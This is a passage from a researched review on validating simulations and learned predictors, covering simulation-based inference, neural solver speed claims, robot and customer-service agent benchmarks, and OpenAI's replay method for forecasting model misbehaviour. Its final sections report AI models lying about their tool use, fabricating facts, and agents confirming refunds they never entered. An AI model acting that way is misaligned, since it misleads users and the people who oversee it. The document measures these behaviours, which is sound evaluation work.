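Neural versions of this repair handle observations with many numbers. One method, RoPE, starts with a small set of real observations with known parameters. The researcher simulates a partner for each real observation from its parameters, then retrains the part of the network that summarises the data so that it gives both the same summary. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that, because the small set leaves some mismatch, RoPE then matches each new real observation with a weighted group of similar simulated ones. The posterior for the real observation is a weighted average of theirs. The matching uses *optimal transport*, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Particle physicists use the same mathematics in *Mind the Gap* (2025) to correct their models with control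 data before estimating anything, and report that this adequately removed the error in their example.

RoPE assumes that the simulated partner contains all the information about the parameters that the real observation does. Ruhlmann and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the simulator ignores one of the parameters. For example, a simulator without air gives the same fall times for every terminal speed, so no simulated partner can help estimate the terminal speed.

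Their own method drops this assumption. It trains a network on 50,000 simulations, then uses the real cases to learn two corrections. The first moves a real observation towards its simulated counterparts, and the second moves the resulting posterior towards the right answer. They tested it with 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 known cases. A simulator that leaves out some of the physics can still give accurate estimates of some parameters. In one problem, the "real" data came from an equation for a pendulum with friction, and the simulator left the friction out. Friction shrinks the swings over time, so the uncorrected estimates of the amplitude were wrong, but those of the frequency stayed accurate.

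The other main tests used real devices. In one, two fans push air through a tunnel, and the network estimates how far a hatch is open from 50 pressure readings. In the other, a camera photographs a light source through two polarising filters, and the network estimates the colour of the light and the effect of the filters. The new method generally gave more accurate posteriors than its competitors, most clearly when there were few known cases. All the methods improved with more cases, so no fixed number is enough.

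Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, object to calibrating on measured parameters, because people turn to simulation-based inference when they can't observe the parameters. They propose learning the correction from text that accompanies the data, such as the instructions given to participants in a psychology experiment or health bulletins during an epidemic. In a simulated decision task, using the text closed the whole gap between an uncorrected network and one that knew the right correction, while RoPE closed 80% of it. RoPE did better than the text-based method on an epidemic model with delayed weekend reporting.

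Their method needs each real observation paired with a simulation run on the same inputs, though it doesn't need the parameter values as labels. The pairing was easy in the benchmarks, whose "real" data were simulated data with an error added. For real COVID-19 data they used a variant that estimates the errors from the network's own posterior, and it predicted the observations much better than the uncorrected network. The true parameters were unknown, so the researchers could score only the predictions, and a model can predict well with the wrong parameters.

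### Whether a model of nature can be validated

All these repairs need knowledge from outside the simulator. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that no amount of such knowledge would show that a model is right, at least for models of natural systems.

One of their reasons is that natural systems are never closed. An engineer can pump the air out of a chamber and control nearly everything that acts on a falling ball, but a geologist modelling groundwater can't seal off the rock or measure it everywhere, so the model depends on inputs and assumptions that nobody has fully checked. Their other reason is that different models can give the same results. A measured time of 1.454 seconds for a 10 m fall is consistent with air and a g of 9.81, with no air and a g of 9.46, or with no air, a g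 of 9.81 and a stopwatch stopped slightly late. Concluding from the match that one of these models is true would be affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring that a model is true because its prediction is correct.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that a match between prediction and observation can confirm a model, but only partially. They say researchers can compare models with one another, and that a model's main value is "heuristic", meaning it helps people think about a system and decide what to study. In a later review, *Models in the Geosciences*, Bokulich and Oreskes (2017) still call modelling central and indispensable to those sciences.

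Much of the disagreement that followed concerns the word "validation". Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that ecologists variously considered it essential, possible or impossible, and that some thought models could only be invalidated. Rykiel argues that validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for a stated purpose in a stated context, which doesn't require the model to be true. NASA similarly defines validation with reference to a model's intended uses. "Verification" is also ambiguous. Oreskes and colleagues use it to mean establishing that a model is true, while engineers use it to mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, use the engineers' sense and argue that verification can achieve high confidence, but call validation the major bottleneck for reliable predictions.

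Rykiel's definition makes validation possible by limiting what validation covers. The model without air, with g set to 9.46, predicts the time of a fall from 12 m to within 0.006 seconds, less than a third of the error in one stopwatch reading. It is valid for someone who only needs fall times from about that height. But its prediction for a fall from 100 m is off by 0.77 seconds, and it is never a valid way to measure gravity.

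Oreskes and colleagues' objection is strongest for predictions far outside the tested conditions, such as where groundwater will carry radioactive waste over thousands of years. Nobody can check such a forecast before relying on it. A model's good record under present conditions supports the forecast only to the extent that the model includes the processes that will matter later, and a match with present data can't establish that.

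## Learned predictors trained and tested on simulated data

Oreskes and colleagues pointed out that different models can give the same results. The problem is worse for a learned model because nobody wrote its mechanism down. If a network trained on data from a simulator predicts new data from the same simulator almost perfectly, its user can probably rely on it for more data of the same kind. But the score doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers, or whether it could answer a different question about the same system.

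### Predicting simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this with planets because physicists know the mechanism. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and orbits 0.3 to 42 times as wide as Earth's. They calculated each planet's path under Newtonian gravity, ignoring the planets' weak pull on one another, and recorded 1,000 positions per system, weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest.

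The model tested was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to pick the bins for the next position, much as a language model picks the next word from a fixed vocabulary.

The transformer's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a planet moves little between observations. A rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is has a mean squared error about 650 times smaller than guessing the orbit's average position, or an R² of 0.998, without any physics. Stronger evidence is that the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

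### How an inductive bias probe works

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why the orbits are ellipses and made it possible to calculate things that Kepler's laws couldn't, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

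Their method relies on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The tester *fine-tunes* the trained network, continuing its training on a small new data set, and then examines its predictions for unseen cases. If the network has learned the underlying state of the system, it should generalise in terms of that state.

In a simple test case, the network reads a list of moves that take a counter left, right or nowhere along a row of five squares. The testers label each square 0 or 1 at random, and each list takes the label of the square it ends on. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists and have it label other lists, then repeat this with 100 random labellings. If the network keeps track of the counter's square, two lists that end on the same square should always get the same label, while two that end on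 different squares should get the same label only as often as chance.

Vafa and colleagues score each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on these move lists always predicted a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart.

An orbit's state consists of the relative position, relative velocity and masses. The researchers made 100 small data sets whose answers were weighted sums of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. They compared these copies with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. When the oracle gives two inputs similar answers, the transformer should too, but it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

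### The force law that the transformer implied

Newton's law says that the force between a star and a planet is

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of this force on thousands of simulated orbits. A light planet's mass barely affects its path, so nobody could infer it from the positions alone. They therefore included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left the distance as the only thing that changed within an orbit.

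They then used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the transformer's predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so it is more likely that its forces follow no short formula and the search was fitting errors. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the test could be passed. Retraining the network on pairs of bodies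 with similar masses still gave the wrong law, a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

Work on the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and telling them apart does not improve the predictions of a network trained only to predict moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

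### Why Newton's law failed to emerge

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced the failure partly to the way the researchers had set up the task. It found that the published transformer represented space only roughly. A network that receives positions as bins must learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after 20 billion training tokens, the best linear read-out of a coordinate from the network's internal representation of the bins had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

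Using fewer bins improved the map, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. With ordinary numbers, however, small errors built up from step to step until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors. With the best noise level, this version predicted better than the best version with bins at every data size tested.

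Newton's law still didn't emerge until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions the network could use. Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, where gravity causes an acceleration of 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 time units. It goes from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199), but it arrives at (0.980, 0.199). The shift of 0.04 towards the star is the acceleration times the square of the time step, 1 × 0.2². A network given only two positions has to calculate this shift to predict the next one, so it needs something equivalent to the force, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue it.

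Liu and colleagues checked which quantities they could read out of each network with a linear formula. The table gives the R² of the best read-out:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that used Kepler's geometry over the one that used Newton's forces.

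The remedy depended on knowing the answer in advance, as Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two. They also gave every star the same mass. In the original simulations the mass varied, so two positions don't determine the next one, and the network needs a third to work out how strongly the star pulls.

### When a predictor needs the law

A predictor can be useful without having learned the law. The network that fits ellipses is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict the positions of planets like those in the training data. Training can still be useful when a model scores low on the probe. After learning to predict Othello moves, a transformer judged which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

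The law matters when the motion changes in a way the past positions don't reflect. Suppose a spacecraft on the circular orbit above briefly fires its engine and gains 10% in speed, so that its new orbit reaches a distance of 1.53. A network that continues an ellipse through the last 100 positions would probably predict positions near the old circle until most of those 100 came from after the burn. A network that combines the force with the last two positions would need only two new observations.

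A user also needs the law to calculate a quantity the network wasn't trained to predict, or to learn from the network how an unfamiliar system works. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the mechanism to predict reliably far outside its training data. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

### Neural substitutes for equation solvers

Many engineers use learned predictors only for speed. A conventional fluid solver divides space into a grid and solves the fluid equations in small time steps, which can take hours. A neural solver trained on the conventional solver's results returns an answer in a fraction of a second. Researchers usually score it by relative error, the size of the difference between its answer and a reference simulation divided by the size of the reference. Like any score against a simulator, relative error doesn't include the reference's own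 error.

Since the conventional solver already gives the answer, the main attraction of a learned predictor is its speed, which is easy to exaggerate. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, say that a fair comparison should match the methods on accuracy or running time and use a conventional solver that is efficient for the problem.

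The rule on accuracy is necessary because any solver runs faster on a coarser grid. In a two-dimensional flow, a 64 by 64 grid has 16 times fewer points than a 256 by 256 grid and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the coarse run needs at least 64 times less computation. Comparing a moderately accurate network with the fine-grid solver that made its training data therefore attributes to the network a speedup that the solver could also get from a coarser grid.

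McGreivy and Hakim searched the literature up to April 2023 and found 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver on a fluid-related equation. They judged that 60 of these papers (79%) broke at least one of the rules, relying on their own expertise and giving papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also re-ran ten results with stronger solvers. The conventional solver won in seven cases. In the other three the network's advantage shrank, in two of them from about 1,000 times to 7 times.

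They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Of the 76 papers claiming an advantage, 61 mentioned speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Users of physics-informed neural networks generally know that the method is slower, but only five of 60 randomly sampled papers on it mentioned either in the abstract.

### What researchers have found since the review

Recent comparisons with strong solvers support the narrower claim that neural solvers are often faster when moderate accuracy is enough. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compared networks with well-matched solvers on flow through porous rock, a turbulent two-dimensional flow and the air pressure on cars. At low to moderate accuracy the networks were faster on all three problems, and about ten times faster on the turbulent flow. At high accuracy the conventional solvers did better,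 because the networks stopped improving. In the porous-rock problem, eight times as much training data reduced the error only from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold would take about 2,000 times as much data.

Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the cost of training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, show how much it can matter. In one well-known application, a network takes 0.005 seconds per run and the solver 2.2 seconds, a speedup of 440. But generating the training data and training the network took about 12 hours. The researchers needed 30,000 runs, which would have taken the solver 18.3 hours. The network took 12 hours plus two and a half minutes, so the real gain was about 1.5 times. The number of runs at which the network starts to save time is

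(12 × 3,600) / (2.2 − 0.005) ≈ 20,000

If a fair comparison reduced the speedup to 7, the solver would take only 0.035 seconds per run, and the network would have to run about 1.4 million times to save as much time as its training took.

The same problem appears outside fluids. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, re-tested a network that designs stiff structures, correcting one part of the comparison at a time:

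| Comparison | Network's speedup |
|---|---|
| Published timings | 134 |
| Both published programs on the same computer | 78.6 |
| Efficient version of the same conventional algorithm | 18.6 |
| Efficient version, stopped when its design is as stiff as the network's | 3.47 |

The researchers chose the stopping point after the runs, which favours the conventional program. A second network they examined in depth was slower than the conventional program on all six two-dimensional problems at equal stiffness. They judged that 11 of 28 speed claims in a sample of published papers lacked evidence of equal design quality, while the count was eight when language models acted as judges.

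Some developers now publish comparisons that are less favorable to their own networks. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) reports the time per frame for ten problems on one graphics processor. The conventional solver was 2.8 to 36 times faster on six problems, the two were about equal on two, and the network was 2.6 and 3.0 times faster on the remaining two. The network was faster on problems where the solver took a long time to compute each frame.

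*NPSolver* (2026) reports that its network solves Poisson's equation more than 15 times faster than an iterative solver, which improves an initial guess step by step. The network took 9 milliseconds and the iterative solver 152, at equal error on the same hardware, so the comparison satisfies the rule on accuracy. The baseline may still be too weak, because in two of McGreivy and Hakim's re-runs on the same equation, replacing iterative solvers with a direct one turned a network's advantage into a large disadvantage.

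### Tests that separate patterns from mechanism

Even a fair speed comparison doesn't show whether the network will work in conditions the test didn't cover. Testing it on a wider range of inputs is the most direct check, as the galaxy network's failure on unusually crowded universes shows. The car study found large errors even among designs from the same data set, with the worst on a fairly tall vehicle. Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared published scores for two popular network designs and found that the same one beat the other on every task in one benchmark, 43% of tasks in another and 20% in a third.

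For systems that change over time, the tester can also run the network for longer than it ran in training. In Huang and Stuart's two-dimensional flow, each predicted state became the input for the next prediction, and errors that were small after one step grew over 30 steps. Training the network on several steps at a time slowed the growth but didn't stop it. A conventional solver also accumulates errors, but a finer grid reduces them predictably.

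Another approach is to check a quantity that follows from the mechanism but that the network was not trained to predict. Huang and colleagues examined a network for an equation whose solution depends on a *kernel*, a function that gives the response at one point to a push at another. The correct kernel is symmetric, so pushing at A and measuring at B gives the same result as pushing at B and measuring at A. The network's test error was only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but its kernel was asymmetric and had the wrong values at the boundary. A network can give accurate answers despite such an error if the test inputs are too alike. For example, if every test pushes equally hard at A and B, the network can swap the two effects without changing the total.

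Researchers disagree about how to measure such hidden quantities. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning, which the inductive bias probe relies on, can destroy the knowledge the probe is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal values. On systems outside the training range, the formula's output had a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square law, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made the network use mass, which stays constant along an orbit, instead of speed and distance.

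Fine-tuning can also make a network look more capable than it is. Internò and colleagues found that networks that had failed to predict the explosion of a simulated supernova still gave accurate energy estimates for it after fine-tuning.

Their result weakens the claim that the transformer had learned nothing about force, but doesn't show that it predicts orbits by calculating forces. In the follow-up experiments, force was also fairly easy to read out of the network that fitted ellipses, with an R² of about 0.9. A read-out shows that the information is present, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network uses it when learning a new task. Someone who plans to fine-tune a network needs to know whether it will use the information, even if the fine-tuning itself is what prevents this.

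All of these tests are easier when the tester knows the law. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher using read-outs must know in advance what to look for. In a new field, a researcher could still compare the formulas that symbolic regression finds in different samples of a network's predictions. The five force laws contradict one another, which would have warned even a researcher who didn't know Newton's law. Five matching formulas would be better evidence, though they could all reflect the same mistake.

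## Testing learned agents in simulated settings

Unlike a network that predicts orbits, an agent such as a robot or a shopping assistant changes the situation it has to deal with next each time it acts. A simulator used to test an agent therefore has to respond to what the agent does. If a simulated gripper knocks a cup, the cup has to fall, and if a shopping assistant asks for an order number, the simulator has to supply one. The score is usually the share of attempts in which the agent completes its task.

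Testers mostly want that score to predict how an agent will perform in the real world. A company that runs a robot in simulation wants to know how often the robot would succeed in a real kitchen, or at least which of two versions would succeed more often. The difference between an agent's results in the simulator and in the real world is called the *simulation gap*, and it is the counterpart of the discrepancy term in physical science. Several groups have measured it for robots, customer-service agents and chatbots by running the same agent in both settings.

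### How well a simulator ranks robot policies

Roboticists call the network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements a *policy*. To judge a simulator, they run several policies both in the simulator and on a real robot, then compare the two lists of scores. Jain, Zhang and colleagues, in *POLARIS*, use two measures for this. One is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √[ Σ(R − R̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)² ]

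where R is a policy's real score, S is its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the policies. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

The other measure is the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest real difference in score among those pairs. If there are no such pairs, the value is 0. The MMRV is the average of these worst cases over the N policies:

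MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator reverses i and j, otherwise 0]

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 50% and 40% of real attempts, and a tester has three simulators to choose from:

| | A | B | C | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 50% | 40% | | |
| Simulator X | 60% | 20% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Simulator Y | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
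| Simulator Z | 40% | 25% | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |

Simulator X reverses B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. Simulator Y reverses A and B, so a user who relied on it would choose a policy that succeeds 30 points less often, and its MMRV is three times as large. Simulator Z gets a perfect result on both measures although it halves every success rate. It would work very well for choosing the best policy, but someone using it to decide whether A is good enough to sell would expect A to fail on 60% of attempts, when its real failure rate is 20%.

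### Robot arms in scanned rooms

The best-known earlier attempt is SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy common robot set-ups. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, ran more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two kinds of robot and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. But SIMPLER uses a photograph as the background, which works only if the camera stays still, and most newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. Jain and colleagues add that SIMPLER's scores didn't track real performance well for recent general-purpose policies.

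Hand-built benchmarks can be even less informative. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned five policies on data from one such benchmark, Libero, and tested them on it. Nearly all succeeded in 90% to 95% of attempts, but on real robots the same policies ranged from poor to very good.

POLARIS builds simulated rooms from video. A user films the room for two to five minutes, and software turns the film into a cloud of small coloured discs that looks realistic from any angle, along with a solid surface for collisions. A generative model makes the movable objects from photographs, and a physics engine computes how everything moves. A new room takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

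The researchers tested the five policies in six real rooms and in simulated copies of them. Each policy made 20 attempts in each real room, 600 in total, and earned a score between 0 and 1 for how far it got in reaching, lifting and placing the objects. The researchers also ran more than 93,000 simulated attempts, but the main comparison used only 1,500 of them, 50 per policy in each room. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83 across the rooms, and the lowest was 0.81.

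The policies tested in the simulator were adjusted versions of those on the real robots. Without adjustment, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies reliably. Jain and colleagues traced most of the problem to small visual differences, such as slightly wrong lighting and missing shadows, that people hardly notice but that disrupt a policy. They therefore trained each policy a little further on a mixture containing 10% simulated data, using about 350 demonstrations that people had recorded in 15 other simulated scenes. Because the test used different rooms and tasks, this mainly taught the policies what the simulator's images look like. A few hundred training steps raised the correlation considerably, 1,000 worked consistently, and far more than that lowered it again.

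A test of frozen models would rule out this adjustment. But the roboticists only want to know which policy will do best on a real robot, so adapting the policies to the simulator is acceptable as long as the simulated ranking still matches the real one. Only real runs can show whether the rankings match, or when to stop training. The adjustment didn't help every policy equally. PaliGemma still did worse in simulation than its real performance would suggest, possibly because it started without any training on robot data.

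The correlation of 0.83 is also less certain than the number of runs suggests. Jain and colleagues calculated its uncertainty by resampling the attempts, which shows how much it would vary if the same five policies ran again, but not how the simulator would rank other policies. If the five are a random sample of all policies, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.2 to 0.99. Using six rooms does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the same five policies appeared in each. The scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots, but only four of the policies had RoboArena scores.

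The ranking held up when the researchers made the physics less accurate by varying the objects' mass and friction by up to 20% and the strength of the robot's motor control by up to 10%. Every policy's score fell, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher. Tests of this kind cover only rigid objects, because cloth, soft items and complicated contacts are hard to simulate. Jain and colleagues recommend POLARIS for quick estimates during development, but say it doesn't entirely replace real trials.

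Some researchers want to replace the physics engine with a learned model that generates video of what would happen after each action. In the same comparison, Ctrl-World, an open model of this kind, often produced impossible images when the robot touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.23, which means that each policy's worst ranking error involved, on average, a 23-point difference in real performance.

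### Customers played by language models

Many tests of language-model agents need someone for the agent to talk to, and testers usually have another language model play that person. τ-Bench, a widely used example, simulates a shop's customer service. The agent can look up and change records in the shop's database and must follow the shop's rules. The simulated customer follows written instructions, for example to return one order and change another. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies contain all the required information.

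Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent fixed as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and changed only the model that played the customer. Each row gives the average of three runs through all 115 shopping tasks:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

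The 9-point difference between the top and bottom rows is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. It is also large enough to change which of two agents ranks higher if their developers use different simulated customers. The researchers can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer or its training data included the tasks.

They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. To choose the tasks, they ran τ-Bench five times with GPT-4o on both sides and sorted the tasks into six levels, according to whether the agent had succeeded in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the runs. They picked three tasks from each level, and each participant did four of the 18. Their measure of the human-simulator gap is

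gap = Σᵢ wᵢ × |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|

where Hᵢ and Sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants the gap was 15.1 points. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the human ones. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

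The overall averages hide most of this, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The six levels are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average is 50%, only about 5 points above the agent's average of 45.2% with US participants.

However, part of the 15 points comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Five runs are a noisy measure of difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will be sorted into the 0% level. In later runs, with a person or with the same simulated customer, the agent will sometimes succeed. If tasks of every difficulty are equally common, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still show an average gap of about 11 points. The gap of 15.1 is therefore weaker evidence against simulated customers than it looks, though the 30.8% at the hardest level is about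 twice what this effect would produce.

Comparisons between groups of people are more reliable, because every group faced the same tasks and the same sorting error. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of customers who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Among participants aged 55 or over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the 33.4% figure comes from only 22 people. A developer who tested the agent only with simulated customers would not have seen this difference. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

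The simulated customers also behaved differently from people. They asked a question in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind to find out who caused the failure. With simulated customers, the agent caused 49% of failures and the customer 40%. With human customers, the agent caused 24% and the customer 62%, often because people misunderstood the task or followed only part of the instructions. A developer working from simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused customers.

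Errors in such a test can come from writing the tasks, simulating the customer or judging the result, and Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that they multiply. If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what the test should measure, only 42% is left. Caban presents the formula as a rough guide, not a theorem, and it assumes that the errors are independent. But faults in the tasks alone can be serious. Caban cites a review's finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline booking tasks.

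### Language models as judges

A shop's database can show whether an agent completed a task, but many companies have no such check for their own products. They let simulated customers talk to each version of an agent, have another language model score the conversations, and release the version with the higher score. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this procedure on tasks where a database does show whether the agent succeeded. They built 25 agents from 14 models by six providers, running most of the models at two randomness settings, and collected about 3,700 conversations on the successor to τ-Bench.

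The judge's ranking of the 25 agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their actual success rates, and 0.93 when a model from another company played the customers. The agents ranged from weak to very strong, though, which makes them easy to rank. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the judge ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When they differed by less, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), compared with 50% for guessing. These mistakes would barely raise the MMRV, since each involves a gap of less than 10 points. But developers deciding on a release usually have to choose between nearly equal versions.

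Some of the 27 errors may come from sampling noise rather than the judge. Each agent had about 150 conversations, so the standard error of the difference between two success rates is up to 6 points, and the agent with the lower measured rate may sometimes be the better one. The average of four judges was also wrong on 27 pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, just as simulators from one family can share an error.

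The judge in these results had the full record, including the agent's actions in the database. Bodhwani and colleagues also asked three people to rate how satisfied a customer would be with each of 150 conversations. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations that the panel rated as satisfying (57.5%), against 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings gave no information about success. A customer who receives a polite confirmation of a refund can't tell that the agent never entered it. In the larger set that the judge assessed, 20% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40% overall. Many teams check an automated judge by whether it agrees with human ratings of satisfaction, and a judge could pass that check and still be poor at detecting whether the agent did its job.

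The choice of simulated customers affected the scores here too. The researchers replaced the benchmark's cooperative default customer with six types who differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness. In a test with 12 versions of one agent, some deliberately impaired, the average success rate fell from 47% to 27%.

The rank correlation of 0.94 measures agreement between a judge and a database on simulated customers only. Bodhwani and colleagues say they haven't tested whether it holds for live customers. The study with human customers can't answer this because it used a single agent, and ranking requires more than one.

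### Replaying real conversations

A company whose product already has users doesn't have to invent them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses records of real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
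2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader, also a language model, mark each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. Use the share of marked replies as the forecast for each kind.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The method simulates only the reply, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic users. It can't show how users would react to that reply, though in early trials simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides some of the grader's faults. If the grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

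Williams and colleagues tested the method on three releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using a total of about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before any of them had looked at the real rates. During the analysis, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method.

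They measure the error of a forecast f against the real rate p as a ratio:

error = max(f/p, p/f)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error as the ratio between the predicted and real rates. If the real rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio is useful because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, and ordinary differences would mostly reflect the common kinds of behavior. The researchers add half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The paper reports a median error of 1.5, with occasional errors about ten times larger.

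### Comparing the forecasts with simpler ones

For decisions about a release, it may be enough to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their replayed conversations with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of harmful content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

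The advantage is real but rests on few cases. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to those extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts. Over all 27 changes, large and small, it is 20 against 16.

A harder rival is the forecast that nothing will change, which simply reuses the previous model's real rate. The table shows four of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

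| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast from replays | Real rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
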